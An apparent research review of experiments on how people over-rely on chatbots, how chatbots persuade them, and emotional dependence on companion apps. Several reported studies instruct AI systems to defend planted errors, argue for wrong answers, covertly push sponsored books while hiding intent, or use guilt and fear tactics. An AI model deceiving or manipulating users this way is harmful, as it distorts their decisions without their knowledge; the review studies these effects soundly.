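A traveller asks a chatbot which station a train leaves from. Going to the wrong station would waste 50 minutes, and looking up the right one takes 5. A traveller who is 95% sure of the answer expects to lose 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 minutes by trusting it. That is less than 5, so checking isn't worth it. At 80% the expected loss is 10 minutes, and the traveller should check. At 90%, trusting and checking are equally good.

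By this rule, accepting wrong answers can be sensible. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a traveller who never checks accepts every wrong answer, which is the worst possible score for over-reliance, but loses on average only half as much time as one who always checks. But if the traveller believes the chatbot is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%, trusting it loses an average of 10 minutes per question, twice as long as a check takes.

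If a check catches only a share d of the errors, the rule becomes d(1 − p)L > c. For a source like Ana's, which repeated 60% of the chatbot's errors, d is 0.4. The traveller who is 80% sure would then spend 5 minutes checking to save an average of 4 minutes, so they should look for a better source or skip the check.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) applies similar reasoning to teaching. It recommends that students match their checking to the error rate of each tool and task. For example, it cites earlier work that found error rates of 30–50% in references that chatbots write from memory. At 30%, a reliable check is worth doing whenever the harm from an error would be more than about 3.3 times the effort of the check. Newer models and models that search the web may make fewer errors, but the same reasoning applies at any error rate.

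### Who opens the links

Real users do not seem to make this calculation for each answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the responses came from the fictitious Theta and were wrong half the time. Half of the responses included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three links to real, relevant web pages, in every combination. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

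Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had links. People opened links in 26% of cases. If everyone had had a 26% chance of opening a link each time, only about 93 people would never have opened one, and one or two would have done so every time. Checking was therefore closer to a personal habit than a response to the particular answer. People were also no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong than when it was right.

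Not checking may have been reasonable here. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same regardless of accuracy, so participants had no financial reason to spend time on a link. Most experiments on over-reliance have this problem, and it can make people look more careless than they would be with their own money or health at stake.

Participants got 60% of those questions right when they opened a link, compared with 49% when they had links but didn't open any. They also spent about one minute longer on the question. If the links caused all of the improvement, that is roughly nine and a half minutes of reading per additional right answer, but people who open links may also be more careful in other ways. When Theta was wrong, 63% of those who opened a link still gave its answer, compared with 76% of those who didn't.

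### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The same experiment tested what makes an answer convincing. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and their discernment.

| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.11 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.05 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 0.05 |
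| With both | 80% | 77% | 0.03 |

People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 percentage points on average, and with wrong answers by about 7. They also made people feel less need for more information. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, but only 28% did if it gave one. In terms of the checking rule, an explanation raised p whether the answer was right or wrong. An LLM can write a fluent explanation for either answer, so the explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right.

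Sources had a more useful effect. On average they lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 4, though the second change is small and may be due to chance. Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of credibility, which would lead them to accept more answers, right or wrong. Others wrote that when the linked pages disagreed with Theta, they relied on the pages. The benefit depends on the quality of the sources, which were mostly accurate here.

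Participants also agreed less often with wrong answers when Theta's explanation contradicted itself, which happened by chance in 3 of 12 cases. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would put about half the continent's people in Brazil. Participants agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Most people still accepted the self-contradictory answers, even though noticing a contradiction requires no outside source.

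Asking the chatbot again may be a poor check. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants kept that answer in 9 of them. They then tried each question again with suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed only 3 of 47 answers but became more confident in 19. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but it shows how a person can become more confident by asking again without getting a more accurate answer.

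*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly found that people who checked an AI's answers with an LLM's explanation relied more on those answers, and detected fewer errors, than people who had only the source document. They trusted the explanation no more than the document, but their trust in the AI that wrote the answers increased. The researchers suggest that people accepted more answers and then inferred that the AI was accurate.

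### Signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard logs

Users also show care in visible ways other than opening links. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people (average age 22) recruited from two universities. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 for three kinds of task, each with a 15-minute limit. They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

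The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and told it to defend them if challenged. For the summary and the trip, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it. The researchers cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to group similar segments, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low over-reliance. They found five patterns:

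| Behaviour | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | 5–6 copy-and-paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1–3 a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Starting (summary and trip) | No careful reading of the task in these groups | Reads the task page before doing anything else |
| Consulting (ranking) | Returns to the chatbot for each item | Reads its reply once, then ranks the items alone |
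| Editing (summary) | Scrolls quickly and pastes long blocks | Goes to particular words and changes them |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Pauses, questions the chatbot, then accepts its answer | Pattern absent |

The first pattern, the link between copying and over-reliance, is partly built into the measure, because someone who pastes a whole paragraph of travel advice also pastes its errors. Early reading is more informative because it happens before the user has any errors to accept. One participant with low over-reliance described having an idea of what to say and then fitting the chatbot's text to it, an approach that gives the user something to compare the reply with.

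Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern, but it is the most relevant to beliefs. They apparently suspected a mistake, and one asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" However, they took their doubts to the chatbot, which had been told to stand by its error. One participant reported disagreeing with it until "it convinced me". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they mainly studied scepticism, verification or reliance. That distinction is useful here because these nine people were sceptical and even made a kind of check, but still accepted the wrong answer.

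None of the patterns shows what caused the over-reliance. Liu and colleagues point out that time pressure, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same behaviour. They had also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that anyone who didn't engage seriously might have their pay reduced, which may have encouraged people to rely on it. Most of the patterns appeared in only one task, so they may not apply to other tasks.

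### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

The checking rule predicts that the better people think an AI is at a task, the less they will check its work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants described 936 real tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. They reported critical thinking less often when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more often when they were confident in their own.

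Many participants described critical thinking as checking the AI's output. About a third (114) described comparing it with outside sources, and 125 described testing it against clear criteria, such as whether a program ran without errors. Only 23 mentioned checking the references the AI supplied. Their reasons for skipping critical thinking included lack of time, the view that it wasn't part of their job, and not knowing enough about the subject to improve the answer.

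Self-confident workers tended to report that AI made critical thinking more effortful, particularly when they evaluated and applied its responses, even though one might expect them to find checking easier. They may have had higher standards or noticed more to fix. For example, a lawyer might spend an hour fixing problems in a contract clause that a novice would miss.

The survey cannot show that confidence in AI causes carelessness. Workers may give the AI simple tasks that it does well, which would justify both more confidence and less checking. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, and people cannot report accepting errors they did not notice. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the outputs were correct, so "less critical thinking" does not necessarily mean more accepted errors.

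People can also be confident in an AI without good reason. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from GPT-4o, a model now far out of date. They had to consult it on every problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. They also thought the AI alone would get 17.7 right, or 89%, when it actually averaged 13.7, or 68%. If an error is eight times as bad as the effort of checking, the rule is to check when the chance of error is above one in eight. Someone who believed the 89% figure would therefore not check, while someone who knew the true figure would.

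Most participants (59%) described relying heavily on the AI, often copying problems in and accepting its answers without further questions. This did little harm to their scores, since the AI alone scored slightly higher than the average participant using it. But they judged individual answers poorly, rating their confidence at 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, so their confidence would hardly have helped them choose which answers to check.

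A second experiment with 452 people suggests that the AI was not the main source of this overconfidence. People who used it overestimated their scores by 3.8 points and people who worked alone by 3.9, even though the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

### Whether people who know more about AI are more careful

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to understand, use and judge AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) states the usual expectation that students with higher AI literacy will use AI as much as other students but verify its output more and depend on it less. Researchers have tested parts of this expectation, but have measured literacy in two very different ways.

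Some studies measure knowledge of AI with a test that has right and wrong answers, while others rely on people's ratings of themselves. In the questionnaire in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), for example, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I know the most important concepts of the topic 'AI'" and "I can prevent AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions". Someone who is confident but badly wrong about AI could score very highly on these questions.

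Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, mostly measured AI literacy with tests. In one study, 234 undergraduates answered 25 multiple-choice questions about AI and rated how much of four writing assignments they would give to a chatbot. Their ratings were 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for each additional right answer, or half a point lower for ten. Later studies found a relationship in the same direction in other groups. The correlations below for this paper are derived from its published regression results.

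| Study | Literacy measure | People | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Tested | 234 | Willingness to use AI for assignments | −0.23 |
| Tully and colleagues | Tested | 401 | Reported use of AI tools in past six months | −0.28 |
| Tully and colleagues | Tested | 1,006 | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| Tully and colleagues | Tested | 1,000 | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
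| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated technical knowledge | 246 | Overestimating one's own score | 0.21 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated technical knowledge | 245 | Overestimating one's own score | 0.20 |

Tully and colleagues think that people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. Consistent with this, in their final study, higher AI literacy predicted less interest in using AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but more interest for tasks that don't. Careless answering could also produce some of the negative correlations, because a person who ticks boxes at random gets a low test score and reports using tools they have never opened. In the student study, 42% failed an attention check, although excluding them did not change whether the result was significant.

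These results concern how much people want to use AI, not whether they accept its mistakes. The assignment scale mixes the two, since its second-highest option was to let the AI write the assignment and then check its facts, and only the highest was to hand in the assignment unchanged.

Fernandes and colleagues come closer to measuring carelessness, but their participants rated their own literacy. People who claimed more technical knowledge overestimated their scores more, although this explained only about 4% of the variation. They did not score noticeably better or worse than others. This link could arise without AI knowledge causing overconfidence, because people who generally think highly of their own abilities will claim more technical knowledge and expect higher scores even if they have never studied AI. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate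 it. Testing the same participants' AI knowledge would help show whether the overconfidence comes from that knowledge or from a generally high opinion of their abilities.

None of these studies gave people a knowledge test, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded who checked them, so it isn't clear whether people who score higher on such a test should be expected to check more or less. In Tully and colleagues' study of 1,000 people, those who scored higher thought AI was more capable, which by the checking rule is a reason to check less. But someone who knows where chatbots tend to fail can trust most of their answers and still check the few that matter, such as a reference the chatbot wrote from memory.

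## Trust in AI and being persuaded by it

A reader can look up a reference in a few minutes, but an argument is harder to check because it can leave out facts that would change the conclusion, even if every fact it includes is true. People who discuss politics, purchases or conspiracy theories with a chatbot have to decide how much weight to give its arguments without checking every part, and their beliefs about the chatbot could affect that decision.

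### Deference, hidden motives and feeling understood

Deference is the simplest way a belief about chatbots could make someone easier to persuade. A person who thinks a chatbot is neutral, or knows more than any human expert, may accept its conclusion on its authority. If deference explains most persuasion, chatbots should persuade people who trust AI much more than people who don't. Telling people that a chatbot has a goal should make it less persuasive, and chatbots should need little evidence to persuade.

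People may also fail to notice a motive behind a chatbot's messages. According to persuasion knowledge theory, from consumer psychology, people resist a message once they recognise it as an attempt to influence them. The theory predicts that a chatbot will be less persuasive when people learn about the motive or work it out for themselves.

Finally, people may feel understood. A chatbot is patient, doesn't judge and responds to what the person has just said, which may make them less guarded. If so, a warm, personal conversation should persuade better than a cold message with the same arguments, and presenting the conversation as a debate should spoil the effect.

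Chatbots may instead persuade people because their arguments are good, an explanation that depends much less on what people believe about chatbots. If so, removing the evidence from those arguments should eliminate most of the effect, and changing the framing should make little difference.

### Taking a persuasive conversation apart

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature of a conversation at a time. US adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. An AI model summarised the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with a model that argued against the theory, and rated the same sentence again. The analysis covers 2,193 people in two studies, all of whom gave an initial rating of 50 or higher.

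The first study used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, whose average starting confidence was 82. The table shows how far it fell in the main conditions.

| What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline conversation) | 333 | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
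| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
| Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

In two further conditions, the researchers changed only how they measured belief, and belief fell by 10.3 and 13.3 points. Of all the variations, only the ban on evidence and reasoning made a clear difference.

That condition is strong evidence against deference as the main explanation. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. In the second study, people who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered their belief by 1.4 points. If that drop is the baseline, the AI's bare opinion and its stories together accounted for only two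 or three points. But the instruction removed facts, citations and logic together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

Results from the same condition also count against the idea that people change their minds because they feel understood. When Costello and colleagues had another model rate the rapport in the conversations, the AI without evidence built as much rapport as the baseline AI but persuaded far less. The AI that only informed people built much less rapport and persuaded as well as the baseline. In the second study, which used the newer GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. Talking back and forth may help somewhat, but most of the effect occurs without it.

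The test of hidden motives is less conclusive. Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds reduced the effect by only 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be as large as 6.1 points, or 56% of the baseline effect. Participants also learned only that the AI had a goal. The instructions still described it as "neutral and non-judgmental" and didn't suggest that it might mislead them.

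That suggestion may be the part that matters. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning about AI's possible motives and selective use of information cut political persuasion by 48%. This is just inside the range that Costello and colleagues could not rule out, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The topics also differed. Someone who learns that a chatbot is one-sided has good reason to discount its case on housing policy, where there are reasonable arguments on both sides, but less reason to discount a checkable fact about the moon landings.

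### Why trust predicts so little

Before the conversations, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. To test whether trust moderated the effect, Costello and colleagues pooled their second study with two of their earlier experiments that had used the same question. All three had control groups, and together they included 2,594 people.

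The conversation lowered belief more than an unrelated chat did, and this effect grew by 2.13 points for each extra point of trust. The effect was 14.1 points at average trust, 17.4 points at one standard deviation (about 1.6 scale points) above average, and 10.7 points at one standard deviation below. If the relationship is a straight line, the conversation would lower belief by about 7 points even for someone at the bottom of the trust scale. In the second study alone, the relationship was weaker, at 1.2 points per point of trust, and could have been due to chance.

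Trust also poorly predicts which individuals will change their minds. In the first study, belief fell by about 3 more points for each additional standard deviation of trust. But the published margin of error implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so trust accounted for only around 2% of the variation.

This is surprising, because trust ought to matter a great deal. A fact from a chatbot is evidence against a theory only to the extent that the chatbot would not have stated it anyway. Suppose that a listener thinks the chatbot is honest with probability t. An honest chatbot would report a certain finding 90% of the time if the theory were false and 10% of the time if it were true. A dishonest one would report it either way. Hearing the finding should then divide the odds on the theory by

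(1 − 0.1t) / (1 − 0.9t)

Someone who is 80% sure of a theory and thinks there is an 80% chance that the chatbot arguing against it is honest should end up about 55% sure, a drop of 25 points. If they think there is only a 50% chance that it is honest, they should end up about 70% sure, a drop of 10 points. This 15-point difference is larger than the one the experiments found between people with high and low trust.

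One likely reason for the difference is that the survey question is about new AI technologies in general, and a person can be uneasy about those while believing what ChatGPT says about the melting point of steel. Another is that some arguments require no trust in the AI. Anyone can judge whether thousands of people could have kept a faked moon landing secret for 50 years. But arguments of that type made up only 4% of the AI's claims in the first study and 16% in the second, so I would put more weight on the first reason.

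Participants' comments are consistent with trust playing a limited role. When people's belief fell, they mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and seldom its expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief didn't change complained of insufficient evidence, but also of bias. Distrust may therefore lead some people to reject an argument even if trust isn't what persuades the others. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment by Boissin and others (2025), in which people who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI.

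### Voters, warmth and personal tailoring

Studies of voters show a similar pattern. Costello and colleagues report that chatbots canvassing in the Canadian and Polish elections became far less persuasive when Lin and others (2025) stopped them from making factual claims. Hackenburg and others (2025) found that telling an AI to use a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective strategy for persuading people on British political issues. Orchinik and Rand cite Lin and others as finding that people who distrust AI are persuaded less, so trust appears to moderate persuasion in elections too.

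Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the user has increased persuasion less than many people feared, though the evidence is mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) notes that tailoring made no significant difference in the one experiment by Lin and others that had an untailored comparison group, or in Hackenburg's study of 77,000 people. However, an earlier study found that GPT-4 persuaded better when it had personal information about its opponent.

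Yazan and colleagues tested tailoring and warmth separately. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as a group of experts recommended. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same counterarguments with everyone. For some participants it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained its points through their job, studies or hobbies.

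The plain, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and tailoring each made it less persuasive, and combining them only made it about as persuasive as the plain version. Neither detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. These results count against the idea that people are persuaded because they feel understood, although emojis and a remark about someone's hobby only crudely imitate understanding. The experiment could not capture the influence that a friend may have after listening for months.

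Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded by it and more likely to follow its advice. But they measured trust after the conversation, so participants may have trusted the assistant because it had convinced them. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher also followed its advice more, even though they thought it less competent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, by contrast, neither self-rated AI literacy nor trust in AI predicted who was persuaded. Neither study suggests that people who think they understand AI are harder to persuade.

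### When people don't notice the motive

A seller can instruct a chatbot to promote certain products without telling shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top, 22% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally, 27% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61%. The results were similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

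A chatbot's apparent neutrality therefore added little to the influence of its ranking. Its descriptions swayed shoppers instead. It praised sponsored books, but the best predictor of a shopper choosing one was how it treated the other books, which it described flatly or with many caveats. A shopper would find this hard to spot because a dull description contains nothing false.

Only 22% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it led at least 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book. Even if everyone who noticed the bias was among those 34, at least 12 in 100 changed their choice without noticing it. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer people noticed bias (15%), but fewer also chose a sponsored book (41%), because the chatbot didn't use some of its most effective techniques.

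These figures show that people can be persuaded without noticing a motive, but not that noticing would have protected them. Disclosing the sponsorship, with a warning and labels, lowered the share only to 56%, a change that was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether AI literacy makes a difference.

In a much smaller study, knowing about a hidden technique changed people's opinion of the chatbot more clearly than it changed how much the chatbot influenced them. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and instructions to adapt to the person's state. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations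 where it received the measurements and 12 of the 46 where it didn't.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved towards its position about as much as before. One said that even after learning about the sensing, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The disclosure always came at the same point, so the lower ratings may partly reflect the order of the conversations. The sample of 24 people was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on attitudes. It is unclear whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. When it had the measurements, it asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which may have been enough to make it more convincing.

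### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Most of these experiments show how much people change their minds, but not whether good arguments persuade them more than bad ones. A quiz with known answers can show both. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers while a partner tried to influence them. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, or a human paid for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or a wrong one.

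| Partner | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |

Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so Claude both helped and harmed people more than human persuaders did. The discernment score, which is the difference between the two rates, was 0.43 with Claude and 0.50 with humans. Claude's greater influence therefore made people somewhat less discerning, even though the researchers had told everyone that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

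Noticing Claude's deception did seem to help participants resist it later. Sometimes they remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, which suggests they had noticed the deception. After that, they went along with Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. The rate barely changed with human partners. Over the ten questions, compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the decline for right answers was small and may be due to chance. Participants apparently became better at rejecting Claude's false arguments, not just more suspicious of everything it said.

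They could do this because they sometimes knew the answer. A shopper comparing unfamiliar novels makes no such discovery, and neither does a voter who hears only accurate facts that favour one side.

### When being persuaded is a weakness

Changing one's mind in response to accurate evidence is normally a strength. In one of Costello and colleagues' earlier experiments, people who said they were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also changed their views more, by about 4 points per standard deviation. They rated their willingness about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have affected their answers. If this trait does make people easier to persuade, it would be odd to call everyone who is easy to persuade vulnerable.

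It is also unclear whether trust makes people easier to mislead or only helps them learn. Suppose sound evidence moves trusting people by 17 points and wary people by 11. If invented evidence moves them by the same amounts, trust makes people easier to mislead. If invented evidence moves both groups by 5, trust only helps people learn. The experiments on conspiracy theories cannot distinguish these cases, because the AI argued against the theories in all of them. The danger of being misled is real, since Yazan and colleagues cite the studies of voters as finding that inaccurate claims can persuade as well as accurate ones.

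Some researchers have told chatbots to manipulate people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people either a neutral agent or one of two manipulative ones. In financial decisions, about 60% of people with a manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 36% with the neutral agent. In emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, the shares were about 42% and 13%. But the manipulative agents differed from the neutral one in their goal as well as their methods, so these gaps don't show how much the manipulative methods added.

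*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) came closer to isolating the methods. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in one version, and in the other gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

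In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when instructed to, and in 9% without those instructions. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. The version instructed to manipulate was more effective in some of the other tests, such as reversing people's preferences between supplements. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people a chatbot will persuade, though using them may still wrong people who aren't persuaded.

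To find out whether trust makes people vulnerable to manipulation, researchers would have to measure trust before the conversation and then compare honest with misleading arguments. Salvi and colleagues did check whether people stood by their choice after learning which books were sponsored. They let participants keep their book or take a dollar, then offered the choice again after the disclosure. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had first chosen to keep their book still did, perhaps because the sponsored books were selected at random and were no worse than the rest.

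Such a test would have to be very large. Even with 2,594 people, the estimate of trust's effect had a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Two experiments of that size, one with honest arguments and one with misleading ones, would reliably detect a difference in trust's effect between them only if it were at least 1.7 points per point of trust, most of the effect that Costello and colleagues found. Akbulut and colleagues had almost twice as many participants as those two experiments combined, and asked them about their AI literacy and trust in AI. But they asked after the conversation, and their main results don't relate either answer to who changed their mind.

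## Beliefs about a chatbot's mind and emotional dependence on it

Believing that a chatbot is conscious does not seem to make people more likely to follow its advice on factual questions, but the belief could matter more for people who turn to a chatbot for comfort. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, and most had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

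If believing that a chatbot has feelings makes people emotionally dependent on it, correcting the belief could protect them. But the belief may instead grow out of heavy use, which would make it more a symptom of dependence than a cause. People may also become attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is a program.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics or anything they liked.

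The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences) and emotional dependence. For emotional dependence, participants rated how distressed they felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they needed it, on a scale from 1 to 5. At the end, participants also described how they saw the chatbot. The table shows which of these perceptions were associated with the final outcomes after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. A blank means they reported no significant link.

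| Perception at the end | Emotional dependence | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the chatbot | 0.13 | More problematic use (0.05) |
| Seeing it as a friend | 0.04 | Less socialising (−0.04), more problematic use (0.02) |
| Thinking that it shares one's emotions | 0.04 | |
| Thinking that it recognises one's distress and is concerned | | More socialising (0.05) |

Trust had the strongest link with dependence, but it isn't a belief about a mind, since people also trust maps and thermometers. The belief that the chatbot shares one's emotions comes closest to attributing experience to it. If the coefficients are in scale points, a person who scored three points higher on that belief would finish only about 0.1 points higher on the five-point dependence scale, compared with about 0.4 points for the same difference in trust.

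Users who saw the chatbot as concerned tended to socialise more, so this belief may be harmless or even useful, although it sounds much like the others. This may be because users feel supported by a chatbot that seems concerned, but feel they must also look after one that seems to suffer along with them. Fang and colleagues looked at many perceptions and several outcomes, however, so some of the smaller links could be due to chance. They present these results as hypotheses for later studies.

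A bigger problem is that participants described their perceptions only at the end of the four weeks, so someone might have started to call ChatGPT a friend because they had come to depend on it. Adjusting for earlier dependence doesn't solve this, since dependence could still have grown later and changed the perception. The adjustment may also hide a real effect, because the "initial" dependence score came after a week of use. If a belief had made people dependent within days, the analysis would have removed that part of its influence.

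Traits measured at the start don't have this problem. People who had used companion chatbots before ended the study more dependent (0.12), as did older people (0.02). Stronger tendencies to become attached to other people (0.11) and to avoid one's own emotions (0.07) predicted more loneliness, but neither was a reported predictor of dependence. The best predictor of dependence at the end was dependence after the first week (0.76). None of the early predictors of dependence was a belief about the chatbot's mind.

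The randomly assigned features give some evidence about human-like design. At equal amounts of use, people who heard the expressive voice became less dependent than people who used text (−0.11). But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and longer use went with more dependence. The comparison at equal use therefore leaves out any harm the voice may have done by making people talk for longer. The study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more dependent or changed how lonely they were.

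### Who sees a companion as human-like

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or, as a control group, playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 155 who finished, 78 used Replika. After each week, participants rated how human Replika or the games seemed, and how able they seemed to feel, plan and be conscious. The average of these ratings measured anthropomorphism, or seeing human traits in something that isn't human.

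Before learning which task they would do, participants said how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. Those who wanted these things more saw Replika as more human-like over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness did not predict this (0.03). Loneliness differs from wanting company, since a lonely person may have stopped looking for it.

Guingrich and Graziano then searched 29 characteristics from the first day for the best predictors of anthropomorphism. One method kept 20, which together explained 75% of the variation. That figure is remarkably high for a study of personality and attitudes, and is probably an overestimate. With 78 people, 29 characteristics unrelated to anthropomorphism would still appear to explain about 38% of the variation on average (29/77), because a model with so many predictors can fit chance patterns in the sample.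 The published figure corrects for the 20 predictors in the model but not for the search that selected them.

Some of the detailed results also look like chance findings. In the 20-predictor model, people who already believed that AI can feel saw Replika as less human-like, even though the anthropomorphism scale includes items on whether Replika can feel.

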